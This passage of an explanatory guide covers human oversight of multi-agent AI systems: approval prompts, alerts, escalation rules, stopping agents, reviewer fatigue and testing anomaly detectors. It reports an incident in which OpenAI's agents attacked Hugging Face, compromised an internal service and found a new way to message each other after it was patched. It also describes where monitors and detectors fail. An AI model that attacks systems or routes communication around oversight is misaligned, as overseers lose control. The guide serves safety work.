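| Approving beforehand | Rare actions that nobody can undo, if the agent can wait | Many routine steps |
| Supervising and interrupting | Work that a person can follow, with mistakes that somebody can undo | Large groups; work through the night |
| Answering alerts | Large groups; dangers that build up over minutes or hours | Harm that is complete within seconds; dangers that no detector covers |

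Some irreversible actions happen too often for a person to approve each one. In those cases, a person can set a limit in advance and have a fixed rule enforce it, or remove the agents' permission to take those actions.

If each of the clinic's five agents takes 200 steps an hour and one step in twenty needs approval, the approver gets 50 requests an hour and has 72 seconds for each. Most of those requests may be unnecessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If the clinic required approval only for irreversible steps, that rate would mean eight requests an hour. The estimate came from a language model that judged each call without the context of the rest of the run, so an operator would have to check it against its own agents' work.

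A human reviewer can do more than approve or reject an agent's action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's platform for agents also lets a person take back control, change the details of an action or add missing information, and then let the agent continue.

### What the alert has to show

Requests for a decision often leave out information the person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a script may look routine even though the script damages files.

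*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that, in a group, the missing information may lie outside the action itself. For example, to recognise the problem in the finance agent's request for contract prices, a reviewer would have needed to know about the two refusals that the pharmacy agent had received. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the action is reversible.

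The clinic's alert might look like this:

| Item | Alert at 1 pm on Wednesday |
|---|---|
| Danger | Friday's insulin order, 3,000 dollars, may fail for lack of money |
| Evidence | Balance 10,000 dollars; spending 1,000 an hour; link to the bank's own record |
| Deadline | Noon on Thursday |
| Agents involved | All five; none has exceeded its limit |
| Not known | Whether the other departments will stay this busy |
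| Options | Reserve 3,000 dollars for insulin; pause every agent except pharmacy; add money |
| If nobody answers | Call the deputy at 1.15; reserve the 3,000 dollars at 1.30 |

The link to the bank matters because an agent's summary may be wrong, and a reviewer who has to search for the balance may not check it. The options also save time, but a reviewer should be free to choose something else.

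### Whom to call, and what they may stop

The clinic can attach a response to each of the severity levels it already uses.

| Severity | Who gets the alert | Time to answer | What that person may do | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent's owner, in a daily list | One working day | Change the agent's instructions | The alert stays on the list |
| Medium | The owner, by phone | One working hour | Pause that agent or hold its orders | Software calls the deputy, then holds the agent's orders |
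| High | The manager on call, at any hour | 15 minutes | Pause any or all of the agents | Software calls the deputy, then takes the default action named in the alert |

These times are made-up examples, and an operator should derive its own from the inequality above. If the harm will be irreversible in 10 minutes, a rule that allows the manager 15 minutes is too slow, and the software has to hold the action before it calls anyone.

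Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back staged actions (those an agent has prepared but the software has not yet carried out). It makes sense to let many people pause agents but only a few restart them. For example, a nurse who notices something odd at night should be able to pause the ordering agents without first finding the finance manager.

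What a system does when nobody answers an alert should be planned as carefully as the alert. In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode asks the user after repeated blocks, or ends the process if the agent is running with no user present. That is sensible for most programming, because the files will still be there when someone returns. At the clinic, ending the pharmacy agent's process could stop the insulin order, so reserving the money is a safer default.

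Before a restart, someone, preferably not the person whose work is piling up, should confirm that the cause is gone or contained, that the logs are safe, and that no agent still has the wrong information in its memory. A cautious restart begins with a few agents, while the software still holds any action that can't be undone.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI tightened its procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, from August 2026, OpenAI describes monitors that check agents' reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions during training and evaluation. The response has three parts:

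1. The system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do this within 30 minutes after a monitor has surfaced the activity.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment.
3. If the paged teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

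The third rule is the most useful because it settles what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under it, an engineer has to justify letting an expensive experiment continue, rather than justify stopping it. This might have changed the decision of 27 June 2026, when on-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation run.

Even if staff follow the rules perfectly, an hour can pass between the monitor's finding and the pause, in addition to the detection delay. A thousand agents that each take 200 steps an hour would take 200,000 more steps in that time. The rules also work only if false pages are rare. A team can properly investigate two a day, but with twenty it would either pause experiments constantly or start calling alerts false too easily.

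In August, OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation if the paged staff did not respond, and tools to halt evaluations across the company. It was also still defining which behaviour triggers which level of escalation, and who may isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the new rules, states that unresolved issues will pause the work automatically, but according to OpenAI, staff pause it.

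### Stopping one agent, a group or everything

How much to stop depends on how far the problem has spread, which the reviewer may not know yet.

| Stop | When it fits | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The fault is in that agent and nobody has used its output | Others act on its wrong output, wait for it, or lose the agent that checked their work |
| A group | The agents share the faulty information or the resource at risk | Halts harmless work; leaves links to outside agents open |
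| Everything | The spread is unknown and the possible harm is severe | Interrupts essential services and leaves many jobs half done |

Stopping only some of the agents can look like a solution while the danger continues. In the vaccination example, stopping the records agent would leave its wrong figure with the coordinator and remove the agent that was supposed to check the total later.

A stop during OpenAI's July incident proved too narrow because the company repaired a compromised service without changing the behaviour that had led agents to misuse it. On 5 July, after agents had compromised the internal software service, OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials. Over two days it also blocked the weaknesses it had found, and it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents were again exchanging messages through the service, using a new method. According to OpenAI,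 the leaders responsible for incident response had not known how significant the communication between agents was.

A reviewer can decide which agents to stop by using the interaction graph to find those that received the suspect information or share the threatened resource. The smallest safe stop covers all of them. If the graph is incomplete or there is no time to read it, a wider stop is probably better, provided the operator has listed the services that must keep running.

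Stopping the agents completely can also cause harm if it happens at the wrong moment. In the insulin run, a stop between cancelling the old order and placing the new one would leave the clinic with no order. Software can reduce this risk by letting agents read and plan while it holds payments, deletions and outgoing messages. It should also give the reviewer a list of unfinished transactions, since somebody may have to complete them by hand.

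### How many dangers reviewers catch

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to one Anthropic report, and 97 per cent according to a later one. These rates prove little by themselves, because most of the commands are safe. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, however, people blocked only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so owners of valuable files might do better.

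People did much better in an experiment with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones.

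Other experiments tested whether people notice faults in an agent's work:

- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six, the code passed the visible checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only the basics.
- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete realistic office, medical and programming tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised.

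| Study | People in this test | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | Actions nobody had requested | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Hidden defects in code | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Li and colleagues | 303 | Deception by a compromised agent | 8.6% of people noticed |

The tasks are too different for a ranking, but some of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from how common the bad actions were. Yan's participants encountered a bad action, described in plain language, in more than a third of their decisions. Anthropic's testers encountered only one among many routine commands, which is closer to ordinary work. An operator who tests reviewers on a batch with many failures should therefore expect them to perform worse on the job.

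Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the problem. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed 43 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Skilled programmers resolved 57 per cent of defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

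Reviewers often lack the records to check an approval later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did. It recommends that teams review an agent's actions separately from its code, because reviewers cannot tell from acceptable code what else the agent did while producing it.

### When people interrupt

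Experienced users of Claude Code tend to move from approving each action to supervising the agent. In Anthropic's study of agents in use, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users.

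Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). The figures don't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

Supervising a group is harder, because people have to decide which agent to look at. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool and dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once. In a test with 16 developers, the tool raised the rate of completed jobs by 63 per cent and let them supervise an average of one more agent at peak. However, they did not report feeling significantly more in control or being significantly more successful at redirecting agents. An operator with a good dashboard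 may therefore be tempted to give each supervisor more agents than that person can check properly.

### Too many alarms

People who only answer alerts avoid the constant prompts, but they may receive too many alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and that 71 per cent of staff in security centres experience burnout. Many of the alerts are false, and analysts routinely miss important ones.

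Hospitals have measured the same problem for years. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. Nurses annotated 12,671 alarms that signalled irregular heart rhythms and found that 88.8 per cent were false.

In process plants, even accurate alarms can be useless if operators receive too many. Before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. According to a guide from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, an operator can manage about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. The hospital group's detector, at 509 alerts a day, would raise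 one about every three minutes.

More alerts can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose judgement gets worse as their load grows, and finds that the safest policy sends them only some of the risky cases. Suppose a strict threshold sends a reviewer 40 cases a day, including 8 of the day's 10 dangerous actions, and the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of those. That stops an average of 7.2 dangerous actions a day. A looser threshold sends 500 cases, including 9 dangerous ones, but the exhausted reviewer recognises only half of those, which stops an average of 4.5. The paper's results come from modelling rather than measurements of tired people, so an operator would have to find out at what load its own reviewers start to make more mistakes.

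### Does human review become a formality?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the original argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the machine. Even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. The operator's skills also fade from lack of practice, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has happened and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

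By the time the agents stop, the clinic's head pharmacist may not have ordered insulin by hand for a year. She may have forgotten which supplier delivers overnight and how to check a batch's expiry date.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that an agent's user has to pursue a goal, judge the agent's steps and foresee their consequences all at once, using records that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They expect long use of agents to weaken the skills that oversight requires. They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train models on human feedback, which can include careless approvals. Later research on automation supports Bainbridge's central point. As *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises it, more automation improves routine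 performance and often reduces workload, but people then understand the situation less well and recover worse when the automation fails.

One reason to keep people involved is that they know things the agents don't. The pharmacist may know that the cheaper supplier let the clinic down last winter, even if no log records it. She can also call the supplier, find more money or take responsibility for a patient going without. Mitchell and colleagues themselves want better human oversight, because developers cannot list and test every sequence of actions beforehand.

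People also seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Users of Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage with a proposal they can understand as a whole. The difference doesn't measure safety, however, because rejecting a plan may often be a matter of taste.

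On this evidence, asking a person to approve hundreds of small steps is close to a formality. There is less evidence against asking a rested, trained person to make a few decisions a day, with time to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial tasks. The experiments above tested users and paid volunteers, not an on-call team whose job is to answer alerts.

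### Remedies

Making an agent's work easier to review had disappointing results in a test at Microsoft. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. Participants working with the agent got the savings from aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant ordering food believed a log that listed three items in the basket, though the web page showed two.

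The researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason to test a new display before relying on it.

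Standing rules, which people set once instead of deciding each time, did worse than expected. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. When asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to decide on every action. The group with rules blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions in total. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The assignment to groups was only partly random, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

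A visible failure makes people more careful, but apparently not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second round. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the rise.

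Warnings also vary in effectiveness. Li and colleagues found that a security warning often increased people's trust in the agent, presumably because they took it as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. After the experiment, over 90 per cent of the participants who had perceived the risk said they would be more cautious, although this was self-reported.

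Other proposals still need testing with people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. Reid and colleagues want operators to set a maximum load for each reviewer and track how long cases have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving a share of decisions entirely to people, which would keep the pharmacist in practice with insulin orders.

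Planted errors are probably the most informative of these measures, because they show what share of errors the reviewer catches. A drop in time per case may only mean that the reviewer has become more efficient. If the reviewer has also stopped catching planted errors, they are approving cases without properly checking them.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also stop by itself and ask. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A sample of 500,000 completed turns gives the most common reasons for stopping:

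| Reason | Share |
|---|---:|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

These requests can catch a misunderstanding before it produces anything a detector could flag. At the start of the insulin run, the pharmacy agent could have asked the pharmacist a question that would have taken five seconds to answer: "May I cancel the usual order before the new supplier confirms?"

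An agent asks for human help only when it detects some uncertainty. If it mistakes "order received" for a confirmed delivery, it has no reason to ask, even though a person would help most in such cases. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and those questions take up the user's attention. An operator should therefore count requests for help as part of the reviewers' workload and keep its detectors running whether or not an agent asks.

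In a group, the request may never reach a person, because a worker agent usually sends its question to the orchestrator, which may answer it. That is fine for a factual question such as "Which supplier is cheapest?", but the orchestrator cannot give a permission it doesn't have. The clinic could let agents settle factual questions among themselves and have the software send every question about spending, access or a rule to the owner. An agent that gets no answer should wait or choose a reversible step rather than assume it has consent.

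### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, reverse or interrupt what the system does. Article 14 also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For a group of agents, stopping safely would also mean planning for half-finished transactions.

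These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first counts as high-risk, but an agent that only buys a clinic's supplies probably does not.

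## Testing a detector before relying on it

The clinic now has detectors, thresholds and a list of people to call, but it hasn't yet used any of them in a crisis. The managers can test them beforehand, and how much they learn depends mostly on the cases they use. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made set of cases for multi-agent systems and the broadest comparison of detection methods so far.

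### An escape room with known answers

Somebody has to read each trace to label ordinary failures, as the experts did for Who&When. Ma and colleagues avoided this by generating escape-room puzzles for which the software already has the correct answers. An observer agent has to pick out the real clue and instrument from among fakes. A clue solver solves a mathematics or programming problem in the clue, and an item manager converts the result to the right unit and adds it to the instrument's reading. The observer then checks whether the puzzle is solved.

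One published room contains two clues, two thermometers, and a wall, a table and a rug that have no purpose. One clue is fake because its program contains a syntax error, and one thermometer is fake because it reads −218 °C in a comfortable room. The real clue's programs return 16, and the benchmark adds a million to that. Adding the result to the real thermometer's reading of 88 °C gives the correct final reading, 1,000,104 °C.

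The software creates the puzzle and its answers together, so it can label every step by comparing the agent's output with the correct answer. If the observer picks the fake thermometer, that step fails. The item manager's step then fails too, even if it adds correctly, because it starts from the wrong reading.

Rooms have one to four puzzles. In the hardest ones, solving a puzzle can lock the instrument needed for another, so a planner agent has to choose an order that avoids dead ends. The researchers ran five models on 200 rooms, with and without a tool for converting units, and ran most models at several randomness settings. The resulting 5,200 traces cost 394 dollars in model fees. Claude Opus 4.8 escaped from 48.0 per cent of its rooms and GPT-4.1 from 17.1 per cent. When new models come out, anyone can repeat the test with new rooms that no model could have memorised.

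### How 25 methods did

Ma and colleagues compared detectors on 17,180 actions, of which 19.68 per cent had failed. Some methods received numbers such as token counts and working times, along with embeddings of the agents' text. Others received a graph of the agents, and the language models read the traces. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for each family of methods; a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

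| Labels available | General methods for tables of data | General graph methods | Methods built for agent groups | Language models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.38–0.54 | – | – | 0.54–0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.51–0.60 | 0.42–0.70 | 0.42 | – |
| A few failures | 0.79–0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.57–0.63 |
| All training data | 0.80–0.88 | – | 0.83 | – |

Having labelled failures affected the scores far more than the type of method did. In the third row, most methods had labels for 5 per cent of the failures, which would be about 135 actions, and the language models had three normal and three failed examples in their prompts. XGBoost, a general method that combines many decision trees, had the best score overall. G-Safeguard, which cuts off agents it suspects, scored nearly as well when it had labels. Only the top two rows apply to an operator who has never recorded a failure, and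 the best score there was 0.70, with several methods doing worse than chance.

The scores in the bottom two rows may be too high because the researchers split the data at random by action, so actions from the same run could be in both the training and test sets. A method with labels could then score well partly by recognising the run. An operator should keep each run, and preferably each task, entirely on one side of the split.

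The researchers set each method's threshold using the number of failures in the test set, which an operator would not know in live use. Even with that advantage, the published scores imply that XGBoost, the best-scoring method, caught only about 59 per cent of failed actions and flagged about 9 per cent of correct ones.

### Silent failures and first errors

Ma and colleagues call a failed action silent if the agents still solved the puzzle. Silent failures made up 7.7 per cent of failed actions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.0 to 12.2 per cent for Opus 4.8 and the two GPT models, and 30.4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Badly formatted output explains much of DeepSeek-R1's figure. About a third of its formatting errors were silent, compared with only 1.5 per cent of its errors in solving clues.

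A silent failure can still cause harm. The planner's errors were all silent, because solving puzzles in a bad order does not stop the agents from solving the current one. But a bad order can make the room impossible to finish. Similarly, in the clinic's insulin run, the pharmacy agent completed its task but left a problem for the weekend. A test that counts only failed tasks would miss such cases.

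Ma and colleagues conclude that current methods struggle with errors in long-range planning, because the average AUROC on the planner's choices was only 0.51. But XGBoost scored 0.87, while language models given no examples scored between 0.19 and 0.36, which means they usually rated the bad choices as less suspicious than the good ones.

When one error led to others, the detectors often missed the first. The table shows recall for puzzles with several failed actions.

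| Method | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all 25 | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| XGBoost | 38% | 65% | 67% |
| G-Safeguard, all labels | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| DOMINANT, a graph method | 53% | 40% | 2% |

G-Safeguard would usually raise its alert after the mistake had spread, which adds to the detection delay. DOMINANT was the best at catching first errors but nearly useless for last ones, so the overall score is a poor guide to which detector gives the earliest warning. First errors seem to be hard to catch mainly because of the kinds of action that tend to start a chain, since recall on those kinds of action in general was at most about 4 percentage points higher than on first errors.

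### What a good score leaves open

MAADBench covers one of the six dangerous states described earlier, the error that passes from agent to agent. Its anomalies are mistakes in an exercise where agents take turns in a set order. No agent exceeds its authority, colludes with another or empties a shared account, and nobody outside the exercise can be harmed. A high score is therefore evidence that a detector can recognise faulty work, but almost no evidence that it can recognise dangerous behaviour by a group.

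Precision on the benchmark also does not carry over to live work, because failures are much rarer there. The table applies the usual formula to a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent over 10,000 actions.

| Share of actions that are failures | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19.68% (MAADBench) | 1,771 | 402 | 82% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
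| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |

As the base rate falls, the share of the same detector's alerts that are true drops from four in five to about one in 550. With the recall and false-positive rate implied for XGBoost, only about one alert in 1,500 would be true at the lowest base rate.

Most published tests have this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors, including those of TraceAegis, SentinelAgent and TrajAD. In test sets with both normal and bad cases, 16 to 86 per cent of the cases were bad, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

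They also tested detectors themselves, on agents that had followed instructions planted in a tool's results. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a base rate of 2 per cent its precision was only 7.6 per cent. Precision rose to 11.7 per cent when the test included only ordinary harmless runs, and fell to 3.9 per cent when it included only harmless runs designed to be hard to tell from attacks. For the clinic, a test made up of quiet weeks would make the detector look better than it is. The managers should include flu season, stocktaking and the week a new supplier starts, and report the false-positive rate for each.

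### Replaying past incidents

The easiest test is to run the detector over the records of past incidents, as OpenAI has done with its monitors. The software should feed in the records in the order they arrived, and only those the detector would have had at the time. For example, if the bank confirms the clinic's payments a day late, Wednesday's payments must not reach the detector until the replay reaches Thursday. The managers set the threshold before the replay. They also write down when the dangerous state began, so that they can measure the detection delay as well as check whether an alert came.

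A replay of the clinic's bad week would start with normal spending and reach the dangerous state at noon on Wednesday. If the first alert comes at one o'clock that afternoon, the delay is one working hour. If it comes on Monday, the managers should check whether the detector also raises alerts on Mondays in good weeks.

Most operators have only a few incidents, and people usually design detectors with the most recent one in mind. A rule written after the insulin run will catch that run, so replaying its records checks that the rule works but should not count towards recall. A replay also cannot show what the agents would have done after an intervention, because the records only show what they did without it.

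### Injecting faults

An operator can get more cases by deliberately causing failures in a copy of the system. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Messages Go Wrong*, with more than 29,000 runs of agent groups on web, programming and office tasks. Their software intercepted a message between two agents and delayed it, dropped it, replaced it with an old one, or removed or changed part of its content. They also ran each task through the same software without the fault, to separate the failures the fault caused from those that would have happened anyway.

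They counted a failure as silent when nothing rejected the message or stopped the run at once, and the task later failed. (In MAADBench, by contrast, the agents still solve the puzzle.) Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---:|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
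| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives, or arrives too late | 0% |

A test that only drops messages would make a detector look much better than it is. *AgentCheck (2026)*, a workbench that changes the results of tool calls, showed a similar gap in agents. Five agent configurations passed about 92 per cent of its tests with failing tools, but only about 48 per cent of those with bad data. Operators should therefore inject plenty of faults that leave a message looking complete.

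In the vaccination day test, the clinic could remove the line "100 doses expire on Friday" from the stock report and let the agents continue. The detector passes if it raises an alert before the order goes out. In the shared account test, the managers would use a pretend bank account and raise demand in all five departments at once, without any message containing an error or any agent exceeding its limit.

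The operator needs to check each injected fault before counting it. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never took effect because the run ended before the software could inject them. Counting those as misses would understate recall. In 1,457 other runs, the fault disrupted the group but the agents completed the task anyway. The operator has to decide before the test whether the detector should raise an alert in such cases, or they will be tempted to choose whichever answer improves the score.

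*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering (2026)* describes a tool for this kind of testing that can inject faults into messages, model calls and tool calls. It saves paired traces of the normal and disturbed runs, but users have to compare the traces themselves.

### Holding out whole kinds of failure

A detector trained on injected faults may learn to recognise the injection. Abbasi and colleagues found clear signs of this in two benchmarks. In one, the text "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of the harmless training runs and 5 per cent of the attacked ones, only because of how a program had generated the runs. In the other, a rule that looked for five fixed phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. When they trained five detectors on the first benchmark and tested them on the second, all scored between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance. The same designs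 scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on the second benchmark.

A language-model monitor that had not been trained on either benchmark did much better on the second, with an AUROC of 0.93. It judges whether each action serves the user's request, which may be why it transferred. Its developer, Meta, had already evaluated it on that benchmark, so the score may be somewhat optimistic. When the monitor runs on an open model, fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts would still be correct at a 2 per cent base rate.

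A detector can also become less accurate when agents use new tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding tool names from detectors that had been trained on them. When all the names were hidden, the AUROC of a detector that read tool calls in sequence fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. A simpler model that had never used tool names stayed at an AUROC of 0.830. The simpler model was already ahead by the time about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar names. Hiding some names at random during training kept the sequence-based detector's false-positive rate between 5 and 7 per cent, although its AUROC still fell to 0.794.

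These results suggest testing a detector on a kind of failure that was absent from its training. The clinic could create ten cases of each of the six dangerous states, train the detector on five states, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each state has been left out once. The managers should look at each result separately, because an average can hide a kind of crisis that the detector nearly always misses. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the cases in five states and 5 per cent in the sixth still has an average recall of 80 per cent.

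Agents that are able to adapt to a monitor can lower its measured recall.

### Changing the underlying model

Ma and colleagues also compared how well detectors worked on traces from different models. The AUROC of one language-model detector varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model produced the trace, while methods with many labels varied less. This is a weaker test of transfer than it may seem, because the researchers divided only the test set by model and the training data contained traces from all five models.

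In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested whether backdoor detectors trained on one model work on others. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Sanna collected 1,198 traces from six models, half of them with artificial backdoors, and trained a separate detector for each model. The detectors were right 92.7 per cent of the time on average on new traces from the same model, but only 49.2 per cent of the time on traces from the other five, which is no better than chance.

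Training one detector on traces from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8 per cent, and telling it which model had produced each trace raised accuracy only slightly further, to 90.6 per cent. A majority vote among the six separate detectors reached 62.8 per cent, because most of the votes were no better than chance. Features based on timing differed most between models. Some of that difference may come from the companies' servers, so moving the same model to another host could also make a detector less accurate.

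Every model in the combined test had appeared in the training data, so the 49.2 per cent figure is more relevant to an operator about to switch to a new model, although artificial backdoors are only one kind of failure. Sanna recommends collecting at least 100 traces from a new model before deploying it. The clinic could run the new model on copies of last month's tasks to check the false-positive rate, then repeat the injected faults to check recall. If either has become much worse, the managers should retrain the detector or postpone the switch.

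### How many cases are enough

If a detector catches 54 of 60 injected crises, its measured recall is 90 per cent. The true recall could easily be lower or higher. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured share, *n* the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 60, it runs from about 80 to 95 per cent. The detector might miss one crisis in five or one in twenty.

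| Result | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---:|
| 9 of 10 caught | 60–98% |
| 18 of 20 caught | 70–97% |
| 54 of 60 caught | 80–95% |

The operator would need nearly 400 cases to narrow the range to about 3 percentage points either way. The top row matters for the test with ten cases of each dangerous state, because ten cases are enough to reveal a detector that misses one state entirely but too few to tell a good detector from a mediocre one.

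A detector that catches all 60 crises in a test may still miss others. If its true miss rate were 5 per cent, it would catch all 60 about 4.6 per cent of the time, so a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but injected cases often are not. Sixty cases might consist of twelve scenarios with five slightly different versions of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 cases provide only as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 20, independent ones. It is better to write new scenarios than more versions of old ones.

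Measuring the false-alert rate takes a much larger sample. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless runs, and they conclude that its false-positive rate is at most 0.4 per cent. At the hospital group's 100,000 actions a day, a rate of 0.4 per cent per action would still mean 400 false alerts a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.009 per cent, the level at which half of the alerts would be true, would take about 33,000 independent harmless actions with no false alerts, but harmless actions are easy to collect.

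### Drills with the people on call

A detector can pass all of these tests and the clinic can still run out of insulin if the alert goes to a phone that nobody answers. Engineers have long looked for such weaknesses by deliberately causing failures in working systems. This practice, called chaos engineering, grew out of a set of tools at Netflix. *ReliabilityBench (2026)* applies it to language-model agents and claims to be the first to do so systematically, but it tests the agents rather than the people who respond to their alerts.

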